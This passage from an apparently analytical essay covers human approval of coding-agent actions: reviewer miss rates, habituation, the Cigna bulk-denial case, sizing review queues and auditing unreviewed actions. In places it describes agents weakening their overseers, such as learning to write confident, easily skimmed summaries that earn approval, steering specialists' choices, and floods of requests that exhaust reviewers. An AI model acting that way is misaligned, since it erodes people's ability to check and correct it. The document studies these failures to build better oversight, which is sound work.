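Users also lose less by rejecting a plan, because the agent hasn't started work and a rejection is often just a request to change one step. This makes $B$ small in the formula for the value of a review.

What people catch probably also depends on whether they are asked about a plan or a command. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Users reviewing a plan are therefore judging something they are already deciding, while users reviewing a command are checking a detail they had handed over, perhaps because they don't know the command. Someone who wants a faster checkout page can tell at once that a plan to redesign the logo is off track, but may not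 know whether a database command will lock the orders table.

This suggests asking people about goals and scope, and having software assess the technical effect of a command where possible. The 39% doesn't prove that people judge plans well, since nobody counted the bad plans they accepted. A good plan can also lead to a bad command, so something still has to compare the commands with the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

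### Why people miss dangerous requests

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses in that task rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports the same effect among trained radiologists and airport security officers.

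Eye-tracking helps explain why people miss rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide faster that nothing is there. They also raise fewer false alarms, so besides searching less thoroughly, they have become more inclined to judge that there is no target.

Part of that shift is reasonable. Let $r$ be the likelihood ratio of the evidence, here comparing wrong actions with good ones. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total loss should refuse when

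$$r > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{B}{L}$$

where $p$, $B$ and $L$ have the same meanings as before. If both mistakes cost the same and half of all actions are wrong, any evidence pointing towards a problem is enough. If one action in 100 is wrong, the evidence must be more than 99 times as common among wrong actions. Severity should offset this. When a wrong action costs 99 times as much as a needless refusal, the threshold returns to 1. A reviewer who doesn't know the stakes can't make that correction.

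Attempts to counter the effect have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe's group tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets was no better than having two people screen each case. Planting dangerous commands may therefore be more useful for measuring reviewers' attention than for restoring it.

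*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed across targets than when they were equal, although rarity had more influence than reward when the two conflicted. This is one reason to expect developers with their own work at stake to do better than Anthropic's testers.

But rarity can't easily explain miss rates as high as 86%. People in a search experiment know what they are looking for, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task and had to notice that one of many similar prompts was different.

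Habituation, the weakening of a response to something a person sees repeatedly, may account for more of it. Much of the early field evidence comes from browser warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded over 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites and a quarter of Chrome's, but 70.2% of Chrome's security certificate warnings. So people didn't ignore every kind of warning. Harmless but badly configured sites can trigger certificate warnings, which gives users practice in dismissing them.

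Vance and colleagues later used brain scans and eye-tracking over a working week in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), and found that attention to repeated warnings fell, then partly recovered between days. In a three-week field trial, people heeded warnings less and less, but the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing. Approval prompts for coding agents, by contrast, tend to use the same box and buttons for listing a folder as for deleting one.

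**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval prompts encourage it because the agent has already chosen the action and the person only has to agree. Expertise doesn't always prevent it. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled got worse at detecting difficult cancers with computer assistance, though six is a small group.

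### Bulk denials at Cigna

The US health insurer Cigna appeared to have built rubber-stamping into its claims process. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna used an algorithm to flag claims where the test or treatment didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said Cigna's doctors signed off on these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit."

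Internal documents showed that doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and it disputed that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happened after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* describes the company's later response to the report and to a lawsuit in California.

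If the documents are right, time per case is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than any approval rate, because nobody can examine a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Former employees said the system didn't show the doctors the file, so telling them to concentrate would not have helped. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests in question. If so, a proper review would often have cost more than it could save. Cigna could have paid those claims, as it once had, or sought permission to deny them openly by algorithm. Instead, a doctor's signature made an automatic decision look like a medical judgement. An agent's log can mislead in the same way if it records "approved by a person" for both a ten-minute check and a one-second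 click.

Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. One patient, a physician billed \$350 for a blood test, lost his first appeal but won before an outside reviewer seven months after the test.

### How agents influence the people overseeing them

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems get worse with use, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. An agent's user also has their own work to do while supervising actions that arrive faster than they can read them.

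Approvals can also feed back into the agent. If a developer trains or evaluates agents on user approval, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent learns to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next review even less careful. This can happen without the developer intending it, because careful and careless approvals look the same in the data.

This is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. Much of it comes from other kinds of automation, users' own accounts, or studies of people writing essays with a chatbot. Anthropic's fall from 17% to 5% fits the claim about fatigue within a session, but nobody in that experiment worked long enough to lose a skill. The paper also addresses the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks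 for permission to act.

Expertise seems to change how people supervise agents. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts were more often willing to leave the test unfinished so they could break up the task and check the agent's output.

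*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports an October 2026 experiment at Anthropic that tested a less visible influence. Fifty specialists in causal analysis used Claude Code to decide whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand an advisory programme. They made four analytical choices, each between two defensible options, and then a recommendation. One choice was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The agent had to argue honestly, and the specialists didn't know about the coin flips.

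| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Analytical choices that matched the agent's preference (chance would be 50%) | 86% |
| Specialists who repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices | 77% |
| Specialists who mentioned the agent in any explanation | 15% |
| Final recommendations that the four coin flips alone could predict (always guessing the commoner answer would give 61%) | 82% |

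The direct effect of the agent's preference on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. The agent mostly influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a German report on the study, adds that the agent usually stated its preference before the specialist had taken a position. But even specialists who had already chosen a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed.

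Both options were sound, so following the agent wasn't a mistake and the 86% is not a miss rate. The specialists also did better work with the agent. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without it and 6% of those done with it. The researchers had told the agent to take sides, which exaggerates the influence an agent would ordinarily have, though Cornelißen notes that an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The specialists knew the methods but were new to farming, and the study used only one task.

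The specialists' own accounts did not reveal the influence, which is worrying for approval. A reviewer who approves an action and gives a sensible reason may be repeating the agent's reason. This also limits what we can conclude from the 39% rejection rate for plans, because users may readily reject a plan that misses their goal while accepting whichever method the agent presented first.

### Writing a request that a person can judge

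An approval prompt that shows only a command asks the reviewer to work out its effect, its target and the reason for asking. Suppose the agent wants to force-push after the user said "clean up the PR":

| | Bare prompt | Fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | `git push --force origin main` | Replaces the shared history and removes 14 changes by three colleagues |
| Target | Implied by the command | The main branch of the payments repository, which eight people use |
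| Why you | Missing | You asked to "clean up the PR", which may not include this |
| Answers | Yes or no | Rewrite the shared history; tidy only my own changes; stop |

To answer the bare prompt well, the user needs to know what `--force` does. The fuller prompt asks what the user meant to do, so they can answer it without knowing the command. It also mentions the colleagues' work, which is the fact most likely to change the answer.

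As with a severity rating, the harness itself should look up the effect and target. If it can't establish a fact, it should mark that fact as unknown in the request, since "backup status unknown" is a good reason to stop and a blank is easy to miss.

The reason for asking depends on who is asked. Before deleting the storage folder that a colleague's billing program still reads, the system should ask the user "Did you mean this folder?" and the colleague "Does anything of yours still need it?" If it asked both of them "Approve deletion?", each could assume the other had checked.

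Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations, such as an agent's argument for its action, can increase misplaced trust and that people rarely examine them in detail. Their suggested remedies include having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's and asking what assumption the approval rests on. Herdagdelen and colleagues' results support the first idea, since the agent usually spoke before the specialists had formed a view. Both remedies take time, and people can fill in a required reason as thoughtlessly as they click a button, so both suit a few serious decisions better than every prompt.

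Related actions can share one approval request. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together. This gives the reviewer context that a single command lacks, but it works only when the changes are easy to undo or haven't yet taken effect.

**A severity label** could help a reviewer in principle. By the formula for $r$, someone who knows that a mistake would be very harmful should refuse on weaker evidence and look for longer. In practice, van der Sijs found that doctors overrode slightly more alerts after the software began describing their seriousness. But when Felt and colleagues redesigned Chrome's certificate warning in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), nearly 30% more users chose the safe option, although most still didn't understand the threat. Strong visual cues can therefore change what people do without improving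 their judgement, and on an approval prompt that could mean refusing authorised work.

A label also passes the rater's mistakes on to the reviewer. Suppose people catch 14% of dangerous actions without a label, 30% of those marked high and 5% of those marked low. If the rater marks 80% of dangerous actions high and the rest low, the overall catch rate rises from 14% to 25%. But it falls to 5% for the 20% that the rater underestimated, which are the actions where a second opinion is most useful. If an automated reviewer already blocks everything marked high, people see only that 20% of dangerous actions, so the label only lowers the share they catch.

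Showing the facts behind the rating avoids some of this. "Deletes 2.1 million customer records; last backup 26 hours ago" shows the reviewer what is at stake and gives them specifics to dispute, whereas a red badge shows only the conclusion. The system can still use the severity rating to decide who gets the request and how soon. An organisation that also wants to display the label could test it by planting requests with correct labels, wrong labels and no labels, then counting both the dangerous requests that reviewers catch and the harmless ones they refuse.

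## Setting how many actions reach a person

Review capacity is the number of requests a person can examine properly in a given time. At five minutes each, 25 requests take just over two hours, which is a lot for someone with other work. Sending many more than that forces the reviewer to hurry and makes alert fatigue more likely. A designer therefore has to consider the total number of requests when choosing the cut-off for review.

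### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

In June 2026, Turan tried to find the point at which more review makes a coding agent less safe. Turan labelled the 125 test actions by hand, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The 125 included 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a package or deploying to a staging server, and 12 that looked alarming but were harmless.

One person's labels are open to dispute, so Turan compared them with those of the three simulated reviewers described earlier, whose agreement with each other was 0.52. This figure is Fleiss' κ (kappa):

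$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is how often two reviewers' labels match, and $P_e$ is how often they would match by chance. If chance alone would produce a match 40% of the time, a κ of 0.52 means the labels matched about 71% of the time. The cautious reviewer and the compliance-focused reviewer scored 0.71 with each other on a two-person version of the measure. The pragmatic reviewer scored only 0.42 with the cautious reviewer and 0.47 with the compliance-focused one. The majority label matched Turan's label for 74% of the actions, so a cut-off tuned to Turan's labels partly reflects one person's tolerance for risk.

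Turan then assigned a cost to each decision:

| Turan's label | Cost if the action runs | Cost if a person is asked |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Block | 50 | 1 |

Suppose an action is either safe or one to block. By this table, asking is worthwhile once the chance that it should be blocked exceeds 2%. But the table charges as much for the first request as for the hundredth, which favours asking about almost everything. In a separate simulation, Turan made the reviewer's reliability, $r$, depend on the number of requests so far, $\ell$:

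$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\ \ell - C)\big)$$

$C$ is the reviewer's capacity. With $C = 25$, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 60% of them at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the share of actions sent to this reviewer and counted the dangerous ones that got through, either because the system didn't send them for review or because the reviewer missed them.

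| Capacity, $C$ | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With $C = 25$, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions get through at the best setting, compared with about 47 when the reviewer sees everything. The 83 include the 52 actions that only needed approval, and each of these counts as much as one that should have been blocked. Weighting the count by Turan's costs might change the best setting.

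Turan assumed this fatigue and did not measure it. No human reviewers took part. Language models played the three reviewers in the agreement test, and the formula represents the tiring reviewer. In the formula, the reviewer starts out perfectly reliable, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

In this simulation, extra requests cause harm because of where they fall in the queue. A request added at the end takes no attention away from earlier ones, and the reviewer still has at least a 20% chance of catching it if it is dangerous. A request added in the middle delays later ones until the reviewer is more tired. If the riskiest requests could always come first, sending more would never increase misses. But agents' requests arrive throughout the day, and most can't wait for the system to sort them.

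The 64% figure is a poor target because two-thirds of Turan's test actions were dangerous. In OpenAI's example from its own Codex use, only about 7% of agent actions needed any review.

### Earlier models of tired and busy experts

Turan credits the tiring reviewer to a system called FALCON and the limit on workload to one called DeCCaF. Both extend learning to defer.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduced FALCON for sorting images into categories. FALCON counts the cases the person has handled in the current session. The simulated person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one example, it starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%. Each case sent to the person adds to the count and so affects their accuracy on later cases. FALCON learns by trial and error, earning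 a reward for each correct answer. If it sends the person more cases than the operator allows, a penalty for sending them rises until it sends fewer.

On four sets of images, FALCON was 0.9 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the next best method, averaged over different splits of work between person and machine. When Zhang and colleagues varied how fast the simulated experts tired, FALCON led by over four points with experts who tired noticeably and by about 2.5 points with experts who barely tired, so some of its advantage probably has little to do with fatigue. The experts' errors were simulated throughout, although one test used a decline measured in people reading mammograms, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON also assumes that every case is equally tiring, which is unlikely for approvals that range from a one-line edit to a database migration.

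*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeCCaF, a method for assigning bank fraud cases to analysts. DeCCaF estimates how likely each analyst is to be wrong on each case, then assigns a whole batch at once without exceeding anyone's daily limit. If it chose the best analyst for each case separately, an analyst who was better than everyone else at everything would get all the work. It also treats some mistakes as worse than others. It can learn from records with only one analyst's decision per case, which is what approval logs usually contain.

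DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% in tests with teams of nine simulated analysts. The experiment fixed each analyst's share of the work in advance and left about a tenth to the machine. The reduction therefore came from deciding who should handle which case, and the experiment does not show how many cases people should see.

A system could also watch for a decline in a reviewer's accuracy without assuming what pattern it follows. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a method that uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers, which is available only for cases the system sent to them. An agent's approval system would rarely find out in time whether the reviewer was right.

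Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning, so false alarms rose. Turan's model includes only an increase in misses, but a tired reviewer might also start refusing good actions.

### Spending 25 reviews a day

Suppose an organisation can do 25 proper reviews a day, and its reviewers catch half of all mistakes. Its agents take 125 actions of three kinds. Class A moves customer records between databases, class B sends mailings to customer lists the agent had to guess, and class C changes production settings.

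| Class | Actions per day | Loss if wrong, $L$ | Chance of being wrong, $p$ | Expected loss per action | Loss prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | \$100,000 | 0.001 | \$100 | \$50 |
| B | 20 | \$2,000 | 0.2 | \$400 | \$200 |
| C | 100 | \$20,000 | 0.001 | \$20 | \$10 |

Reviewers working in order of severity examine all five A actions and then 20 of the C actions, which prevents an expected loss of \$450. If they work in order of value, they examine all 20 B actions and then the five A actions, which prevents an expected loss of \$4,250. Both plans take the same time and include every A action, so the difference comes entirely from spending the other 20 reviews on mailings (B) instead of settings (C).

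The two orders would do equally well if fewer than 1% of the mailings were wrong, because a B review would then prevent less than a C review. If checking a mailing took 30 minutes instead of five, the same 125 minutes would cover five A actions, three B actions and two C actions, and prevent \$870. When review times differ, the system should rank requests by the loss prevented per minute.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ranking on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. Reviewers could check only 144. One queue ranked answers by how likely they were to be wrong. The other multiplied that likelihood by how serious the error would be and how easily a reviewer could correct it from the available evidence. Both queues contained almost the same number of wrong answers, but reviewers could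 use the evidence to correct about 43 in the first and about 102 in the second.

This supports taking the reviewer's ability into account, but the test's design favoured the second queue. Park and colleagues set the ease of correction for each type of error themselves, and their outcome measure counted only corrections. When errors were weighted by seriousness, the second queue left more harm unreviewed, because the most serious errors were also hard to correct. An approver can refuse a bad action without knowing how to fix it, so the ranking for approvals should use the chance that the reviewer recognises the mistake.

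### What severity should still decide

Suppose illness cuts the 25 reviews to 20. If reviews are assigned in order of value, all 20 go to mailings and nobody looks at class A. But if the estimate for class A is wrong, and mistakes happen once in 100 actions instead of once in 1,000, each class A review would prevent \$500 in expected losses and should have come first. A severity floor guards against this by setting a minimum rate of review for the worst class, whatever its estimated value. If the estimate is right, reviewing one class A action a day in place of a mailing would prevent \$150 less in expected losses each day.

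Some approval rules set the floor at 100%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that requires a person's approval if the agent's confidence is too low, the action is irreversible or it costs more than a set amount. Because a sent email is irreversible, an agent that sends 300 emails a day would create 300 requests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a narrower floor, which requires confirmation for every recursive deletion, force-push and branch deletion, however well earlier ones went. That is manageable if such actions are rare, but if they are common, the floor can use up the whole day's capacity, and the organisation should lower the rate or make the actions less dangerous.

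Severity can also determine which other protections an action needs:

| Protection | Effect on a class A action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Second approver | Raises the catch rate from 50% to 75% if the two people's mistakes are unrelated, preventing another \$25 | Each may assume the other has checked |
| Delay before it takes effect | Gives people or software time to notice a mistake and cancel | Does nothing if nobody is likely to notice |
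| Tested backup | If it cuts the loss from \$100,000 to \$5,000, saves \$95 per action | Does not help if the harm is a leak |

The backup saves nearly twice as much as a review and takes none of the reviewer's time. A second approver's time would prevent \$200 in losses if spent reviewing a mailing, so requiring a second approval makes sense only when the potential loss is much larger or one approver might be dishonest. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes enforcing this requirement technically for some classes of action. Each approver supplies only part of the credential the action needs, so one person can't start it alone.

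### Choosing the cut-off

Reviewers' workload depends on the number of actions as well as the percentage flagged. As Jarmak points out, a false-alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm in 100 harmless actions, but 10,000 in a million. A designer can take a few weeks of logged actions, estimate the value of reviewing each and find the cut-off that would have produced a manageable number of requests. In the example, any cut-off between \$10 and \$50 of prevented loss selects the 25 A and B actions.

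Organisations need to measure how many requests their reviewers can handle. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, risk tier and period of time. An organisation would then track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how many planted errors they catch. The paper also suggests comparing how many errors reviewers catch under normal load with how many they catch when given plenty of time. If they catch equally few in both cases, sending fewer requests probably won't help, and the organisation should improve the information in each request or choose different reviewers. Reid and colleagues don't test these recommendations.

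The value of one more review shows whether the capacity is right. Economists call this the shadow price. If a review costs \$10, the value $V$ after that cost is \$190 for a mailing, \$40 for an A action and zero for a C action. A team with time for 15 reviews would gain \$190 from a sixteenth. A team that already does 20 would gain \$40 from another, and one that does 25 would gain nothing. With $t$ as the minutes a review takes and $\lambda$ as the shadow price per minute, the rule becomes to ask a person only if

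$$V > \lambda t$$

When reviewers have time to spare, $\lambda$ is zero and this is the earlier rule that $V$ must be positive.

The price of reviewers' time rises before they are fully busy, because requests have to wait. In the standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length but average five minutes, the average wait is five minutes when a reviewer is busy half the time, 20 minutes at 80%, and 95 minutes at 95%. A team that can handle 25 requests a day should therefore plan for fewer if agents are idle while waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) sets this price equal to the waiting that one more minute of review causes for everyone else.

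The best cut-off also changes during the day. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) proves, for its model of a review queue, that the cut-off should rise as the backlog grows and fall as the AI becomes less reliable. These adjustments can conflict, because an agent that has started making mistakes also tends to fill the queue. The paper also finds that if the workload and the AI's unreliability are both high enough, no cut-off can maintain the safety standard without the system breaking down. The organisation then has to have the agents do less or add reviewers.

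A team can free up reviewers' time by no longer reviewing a class of action with a good record. Jarmak warns that the record applies only to that class, so hundreds of successful service restarts don't show that the agent can safely replace a password. One proposal Jarmak cites would drop routine review once people approve about 95% of requests without changes, but no measurement supports that threshold, and it is a poor test when users approve nearly every prompt. The team should check what happened after the approvals, such as whether the restarted service actually worked.

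### When the queue is full

Even a good cut-off will sometimes produce more requests than people can handle. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output, caps the time reviewers spend and points out that the cap alone does not control the backlog. If 40 requests arrive each day and reviewers handle 25, the queue grows by 15 a day. The system has to limit what enters the queue, and its designer should decide in advance what happens to the requests left out.

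| Rule | When it fits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action | A mistake would be severe and the action is not worth much | The benefit of good actions |
| Let it wait | Delay does little harm | Idle agents and late work |
| Narrow what the agent may do | One agent or task is producing most of the requests | Some useful work until a person restores the permission |
| Raise the cut-off and let it run | The action is mild or very unlikely to be wrong | Some extra harm |

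The right choice depends on what the action is worth. For a class B mailing, review is better than blocking if a correct one is worth more than \$262.50, the threshold given earlier. When no reviewer is available, running the mailing is better than blocking it only if a correct one is worth more than \$500. A mailing worth \$400 should therefore go to a reviewer on a quiet day, but on a busy day it should wait or not go out at all. If the system approved all timed-out requests automatically, it would send that mailing at an expected loss.

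Waiting for a reviewer is safe only while the action is on hold. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents as they run, limits the time for a human response according to how long the action stays reversible. If a customer can download a wrongly shared file within ten minutes, a review queue with a 45-minute wait is too slow to prevent it, so the agent should get approval before sharing the file.

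*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes handling a flood of requests by narrowing the agent's scope or requiring a second approver. Narrowing the scope reduces the number of requests, but a second approver doubles the work when reviewers have the least time. Reid and colleagues suggest slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. Anyone who can make agents produce requests could also use the volume to exhaust reviewers, so a sudden surge is itself a reason to restrict the agents involved.

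Narrowing what the agent can do can also remove the cause of a high $p$. If the harness makes the agent use a customer list the user has selected instead of guessing one, $p$ for the mailings might fall from 0.2 to 0.005. Each mailing would then have an expected loss of \$10, and the 20 mailings could leave the queue.

The designer must also decide how much work to pause while a request awaits review. Jarmak notes that if the agent keeps going, later steps may rely on the action before a reviewer refuses it, but stopping every agent lets one unclear request hold up unrelated work. Pausing only the steps that depend on the answer is a reasonable compromise. Just before the action runs, the system should also check that the facts the reviewer saw still hold, and reject the approval if they don't. For example, if a person approved deleting 40 test accounts and the action would now delete 400,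 the approval should no longer count.

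## Checking the actions no person reviewed

Scalable oversight means supervising an AI system when it does more work than people can examine, or work too difficult for them to judge. Most proposals use AI to help people oversee more with the same effort. For example, one model can criticise another's work, so that a person reads a short list of objections instead of 10,000 lines of code. Triage is a simpler version of this idea, in which software screens every action and picks the few that a person sees.

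The *Singapore Consensus*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), accepts that people cannot approve every step of a long task, and lists batch review and AI-assisted oversight among the alternatives. It also warns that when developers use AI to oversee AI, the people in charge may struggle to verify the oversight itself. If a second model checks the first one's choices, somebody still has to check the second model. Random sampling avoids this problem because it requires no judgement about which actions deserve attention.

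### Why misses are harder to notice than false alarms

People who run a triage system hear constantly about false alarms but hardly ever about misses. A person who receives a false alarm can recognise it and complain, but a miss is logged like any other action, and nobody looks at it unless damage turns up later and someone traces it back. This imbalance pushes the people running the system towards sending fewer actions for review.

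A single severity score also leaves some actions unreviewed, but separating review need from severity changes which ones. If a person reviews everything above a severity cut-off, the unreviewed actions are those rated mild. With separate ratings, an agent may drop a production table without asking because a model classified the action as something the user had requested. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 Codex actions, only three led to a question for the user, so safety depended almost entirely on the sandbox and the automated reviewer.

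### Estimating the misses

Suppose agents take 100,000 actions in a month and the triage system flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers check all 1,000 and find 50 harmful actions. They also check a random 1% of the 99,000 unflagged actions and find two more.

| | Actions | Checked | Harmful actions found | Estimated harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 99,000 | 990 | 2 | 200 |

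Recall is the share of all harmful actions that the system flags. Each action in the random sample represents 100 unflagged actions, so the two harmful ones found there imply about 200 harmful actions among the unflagged ones. Adding the 50 that the system flagged gives a recall of about 50 out of 250, or 20%. Using the raw counts would give 50 out of 52, or 96%.

Harmful actions are 25 times as common among flagged actions as among unflagged ones, so the flag is informative. But most harmful actions are still unflagged, because unflagged actions outnumber flagged ones 99 to 1.

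The same correction works for any mixture of checks. If $h_i$ is 1 when a check finds harm and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the action had of being checked, the estimated number of harmful actions is

$$\hat{H} = \sum_i \frac{h_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here that gives $50/1 + 2/0.01 = 250$. The formula works only if every action has some chance of being checked, because the data contain no information about kinds of action that the system never sends to anyone.

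An estimate based on two cases is very uncertain. At the usual 95% level, a count of two is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the number of missed harmful actions could be anywhere from 24 to about 720, and recall anywhere from 6% to 67%. The team shouldn't report 20% as a precise figure, but it can rule out 96%, because if only two of the 99,000 actions were harmful, a 1% sample would include both about once in 10,000 tries.

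Narrowing the range for recall takes a lot of checking. Finding 25 harmful actions instead of two would take about 12,400 checks, or over 1,000 hours at five minutes each, and the range would still run from about 14% to 28%.

The checkers also make mistakes. If they catch half of the harmful actions in both groups, the true totals are twice what they found, but recall is still 20%. The estimate goes wrong when a flag makes checkers look harder. Suppose they catch 80% of the harmful actions among the flagged ones but only 20% in the random sample. The true totals are then about 63 and 1,000, and recall is about 6%. Mixing the two groups in one queue, without showing which actions the system flagged, would remove this difference.

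### Training on reviewed actions only

Training the next version of the triage model on only the 1,000 reviewed actions would teach it to tell the 50 harmful ones from the 950 harmless ones, all of which the old version had already flagged as suspicious. If the old version never flagged mailings, the training data would contain no example of a harmful mailing.

Labelling every unreviewed action harmless would be worse, because about 200 of the 250 harmful actions would go into the training data marked as safe. The new model would then learn to miss the same kinds of action the old one missed.

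Adding the random sample, with each action counted 100 times, corrects the bias on average. But with only two harmful examples, the model may learn a coincidence, such as both having happened on a Tuesday. It is more useful to work out what kind of mistake each one was and write new test and training cases of that kind.

Refusals are also a problem because nobody finds out what the refused action would have done. If reviewers wrongly refuse harmless database exports, the next model learns to flag exports, and reviewers keep refusing them. Asking a sample of users the next day whether they had wanted the refused action would supply some of the missing evidence.

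Bengio and colleagues favour graduated autonomy, in which organisations relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. An agent's record on the actions a triage system selected for review can differ greatly from its record on the rest, so decisions to relax approval should also draw on the random sample.

### When an audit finds nothing

If a share $q$ of actions is harmful, the chance that $n$ random checks find none is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $q$ gives the rule of three:

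$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 checks that find no harmful actions, the true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 0.1%, or 99 among 99,000 unreviewed actions. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take 30,000 checks that find no harmful actions.

The rule assumes that checkers recognise every harmful action they see. If they catch half, the upper limit doubles to 0.2%. If they catch only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment did, the limit rises to about 0.7%.

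It also assumes that the checks are independent. An agent that misreads one instruction may make 500 wrong price changes. If the 3,000 checked actions came from 60 sessions, and actions within a session tend to be right or wrong together, they provide closer to the evidence of 60 independent checks than of 3,000. The upper limit would then be about 5%. Drawing sessions at random and checking a few actions from each gives more information for the same work.

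### Logging both judgements and choosing what to audit

An audit needs a record of each decision not to ask for human review, as complete as the record of an approval. The record needs to include the severity and review-need ratings, the facts behind them, and the version of the model that made them. It should also include the probability that the action would be audited, because nobody can calculate $\hat{H}$ without it.

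The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds that nobody should be able to delete records of agents' failures. This matters especially for coding agents, which may have access to the machine that stores them.

Audits should concentrate on actions that the system rated high in severity and low in review need, because a wrong decision not to ask costs most there. Survey statistics offers a rule for dividing a fixed number of audits between groups. To estimate the total loss as precisely as possible, the number of audits for group $k$ should be proportional to

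$$N_k \, L_k \sqrt{q_k}$$

where $N_k$ is the number of actions in the group, $L_k$ is the loss from a harmful one and $q_k$ is a rough guess at how common they are. With 990 audits to spend:

| | High severity, low review need | Low severity |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed actions | 2,000 | 97,000 |
| Loss from a harmful action | \$50,000 | \$200 |
| Guessed share that is harmful | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Audits in a plain 1% sample | 20 | 970 |
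| Audits under the rule | 777 | 213 |

Even 777 audits would find, on average, fewer than one harmful action in the severe group. If they found none, about six harmful actions could still remain among the 2,000 actions, with a total loss of \$300,000. Checking all 2,000 would take 167 hours at five minutes each, and an organisation with that much at stake might well decide to do it.

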